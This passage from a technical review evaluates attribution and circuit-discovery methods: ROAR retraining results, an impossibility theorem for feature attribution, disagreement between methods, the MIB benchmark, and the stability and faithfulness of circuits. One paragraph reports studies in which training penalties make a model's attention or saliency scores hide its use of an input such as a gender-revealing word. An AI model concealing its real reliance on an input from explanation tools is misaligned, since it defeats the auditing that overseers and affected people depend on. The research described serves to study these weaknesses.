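The test is also easy to pass. Even the sum of a tensor's weights would pass, though nobody would use it as a ranking. Grad-CAM's pass gives TensorShield only limited support, because Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, while TensorShield compares heatmaps at every tensor. On one measure of image similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for a large classifier also stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

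These studies tested only scores for inputs, but the check would be easy to run on component rankings. The cosine-similarity score for layers would probably partly fail, because it should also decrease with depth in untrained models.

### Deleting inputs and retraining

A deletion test removes the inputs that a method ranks highest and measures how far accuracy falls. But accuracy can also fall because an image with most of its pixels missing looks unlike the images the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

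They therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images, trains new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. The better the ranking, the lower this accuracy should be. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed, averaged over five networks.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
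|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Three well-known methods did worse than a random ranking. Only two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did well. Both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring a single gradient did only slightly better than the random ranking.

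Part of the difference may come from the shape of the maps. Hooker and colleagues found that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, which a retrained network can probably fill in from their neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did well on ROAR and tentatively attributed this to its smooth maps. It then raised another method to a similar level just by smoothing that method's maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness.

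Retraining also means that ROAR measures whether an input is hard to replace, not whether the original network relied on it. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, a retrained network can use the other and lose no accuracy when the first is deleted. The closest equivalents of ROAR for components are TensorShield's simulated thefts and pruning followed by retraining. Retraining similarly narrowed the gap between good and bad rankings of layers.

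### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some scores can be no better than guessing for certain questions. Their theorem concerns input features and has four premises:

1. The method is complete, so the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
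3. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small neighbourhood that the user cares about.
4. The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the current value with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks can do this.

Integrated gradients meets the first two premises, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Now suppose a user wants to decide from the score whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case chances of recognising each of the two behaviours correctly. Then

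specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both.

The proof shows that for any score and any local behaviour, some model combines the two. For example, suppose two models each have one feature, x, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is f(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and f(x) = 2 − x after that. Both go from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, so their gradients at x = 1 differ (1 for A and −1 for B).

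The score of 1 is correct for both models, because setting x to the baseline lowers the output by 1 in each. But the theorem shows that such a score, with no other knowledge of the model, can't be used to infer how the model behaves near the current value of x. The scores could still work on most trained networks, since the theorem doesn't rule that out.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on eight datasets, using attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature's value would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Running the model on many altered inputs is a reliable way to find out, though it can take thousands of runs.

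The theorem applies only partly to component rankings. Integrated gradients works the same way on a hidden layer, so the argument should hold there for questions about small changes to one component's output. But attention weights, cosine similarities and averages of absolute gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. People who prune also want to know what happens when a component is set fully to its baseline. Complete scores can get that wrong too, as min(a + b, 1) shows, but for a different reason.

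*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no full ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable if equally good models can rely on different features. For example, when two columns of a table are nearly identical, one training run may use the first and another the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between runs. The theorem is about inputs, but the ranks of redundant attention heads might change between training runs in the same way.

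### Disagreement and manipulation

Many users compute several attribution scores for the same prediction and hope they match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The researchers then compared six methods for scoring inputs. On a network that predicted the risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001. LIME, which fits a simple linear model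 around the input, agreed much more closely with a version of SHAP, with a correlation of 0.90, but both scored whole regions of the image instead of pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, rather than from error. On the tables, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed with gradient times input and integrated gradients, which agreed with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contributions, as in the example of the two investments.

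Users rarely resolve disagreements this way. In a follow-up study, 86% of responses showed participants either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree more, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the lack of a single true internal reason for most decisions, which lets a company pick whichever explanation suits it.

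A developer can also manipulate the explanation by adding a training penalty for attention or saliency on an input that the model shouldn't use, such as a word that reveals a person's gender. The trained model can then give the word a low score and still use it. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated this for attention weights, and Heo and colleagues for saliency maps. Both studies concern inputs, but a developer could in principle penalise a component's score too.

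### A benchmark for components

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits on shared tasks and models. The tasks are the indirect-object sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. A method scores the connections or components of a model. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring fraction k, patches everything else with outputs from a corrupted prompt, and computes

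f(k) = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m is the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, and the empty circuit has everything patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Two metrics summarise f over all sizes:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, and so is a lower circuit-model distance (CMD). Suppose method A finds circuits with f = 1 at every size, while method B leaves out heads that lower the right answer's logit and gets f = 1.5 at every size. A has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, while B has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. CPR therefore suits a researcher who wants to find the components that help with a task, and CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does.

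*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer entries from a competition on the same benchmark. The table gives results from both papers for the indirect-object task.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
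| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Bootstrapping with better selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

In the original benchmark, EAP-IG did best on average. In the competition, the hybrid ensemble, which averages the scores of four methods, had the highest or joint-highest CPR on all three combinations of task and model for which it was submitted. The bootstrapping entry drops connections whose effect changes sign when the examples change. Among the methods with connection-level scores listed for Llama-3.1-8B, it had the highest CPR on three tasks, but its CMD on the colour questions was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

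A circuit series with a CPR of 2.43 has a CMD of at least 1.43, so the CMD and CPR figures must come from different circuits. A method's rank on one metric therefore does not indicate how well its circuits for the other would perform.

CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, because those with up to 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the range of k. Random rankings scored about 0.7 to 0.75, which is roughly what a method gets if its circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the connections.

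Exact patching did badly on Qwen even though it measures the effects of real interventions. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time doesn't predict the effect of removing many together. Michel and colleagues found the same problem with attention heads.

Methods that score whole components do poorly in the table, partly because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections, so their circuits can't be as small as those built from individual connections. Even so, on the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring whole components with integrated gradients gave a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG on connections. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against ranking heads and MLP blocks directly.

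### Stability under resampling

A method can do well on a benchmark and still return a different circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for connections in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact patching effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

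The researchers then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn at random from the original examples with repeats allowed. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for reworded prompts. It's odd that resampling the original examples changed the circuits more than using new ones did. The averages may not be comparable, since they didn't reword the prompts for one of the three tasks.

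Changing the settings had larger effects. On a task where Llama had to complete a year with a later one, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. They shared three connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The highest possible index for circuits of these sizes is 0.36, so the difference in size only partly explains the low figure. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so their behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

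The indirect-object results are weaker evidence. The circuits for that task in the same model had only 3 to 12 connections. They disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it isn't surprising that they have little in common.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They note that the index weights every connection equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its other connections change. The rankings of retrieval heads showed this pattern, as new samples mostly changed which heads near the cut-off were included.

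### Whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

All these comparisons assume that a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. Then they checked each circuit's answers on new prompts, usually by counting how many matched the full model's answers. Among circuits from four discovery methods, including EAP and EAP-IG, the more faithful circuit gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

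How often faithfulness ranks the worse of two circuits higher depends heavily on the values that replace the excluded signals. The researchers also made pairs by swapping parts in and out of published circuits. On the task of completing a year, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when they used signals from other prompts as replacements, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. But zeros worked better than averages in comparisons with the published indirect-object circuit, where faithfulness misranked 3.9% of pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

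Geng and colleagues blame the altered signals that the remaining parts receive. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors. Deleting pixels causes much the same problem, but retraining can't solve it here because it would change the mechanism the researcher wants to find.

Their standard of comparison has the same weakness, since they also replaced the excluded signals when testing the answers. Some of the errors are also tiny. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacement signals for each, a single changed answer can create a gap of 0.33 points. But on the four language-model tasks, 333 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points even when the replacement signals came from other prompts.
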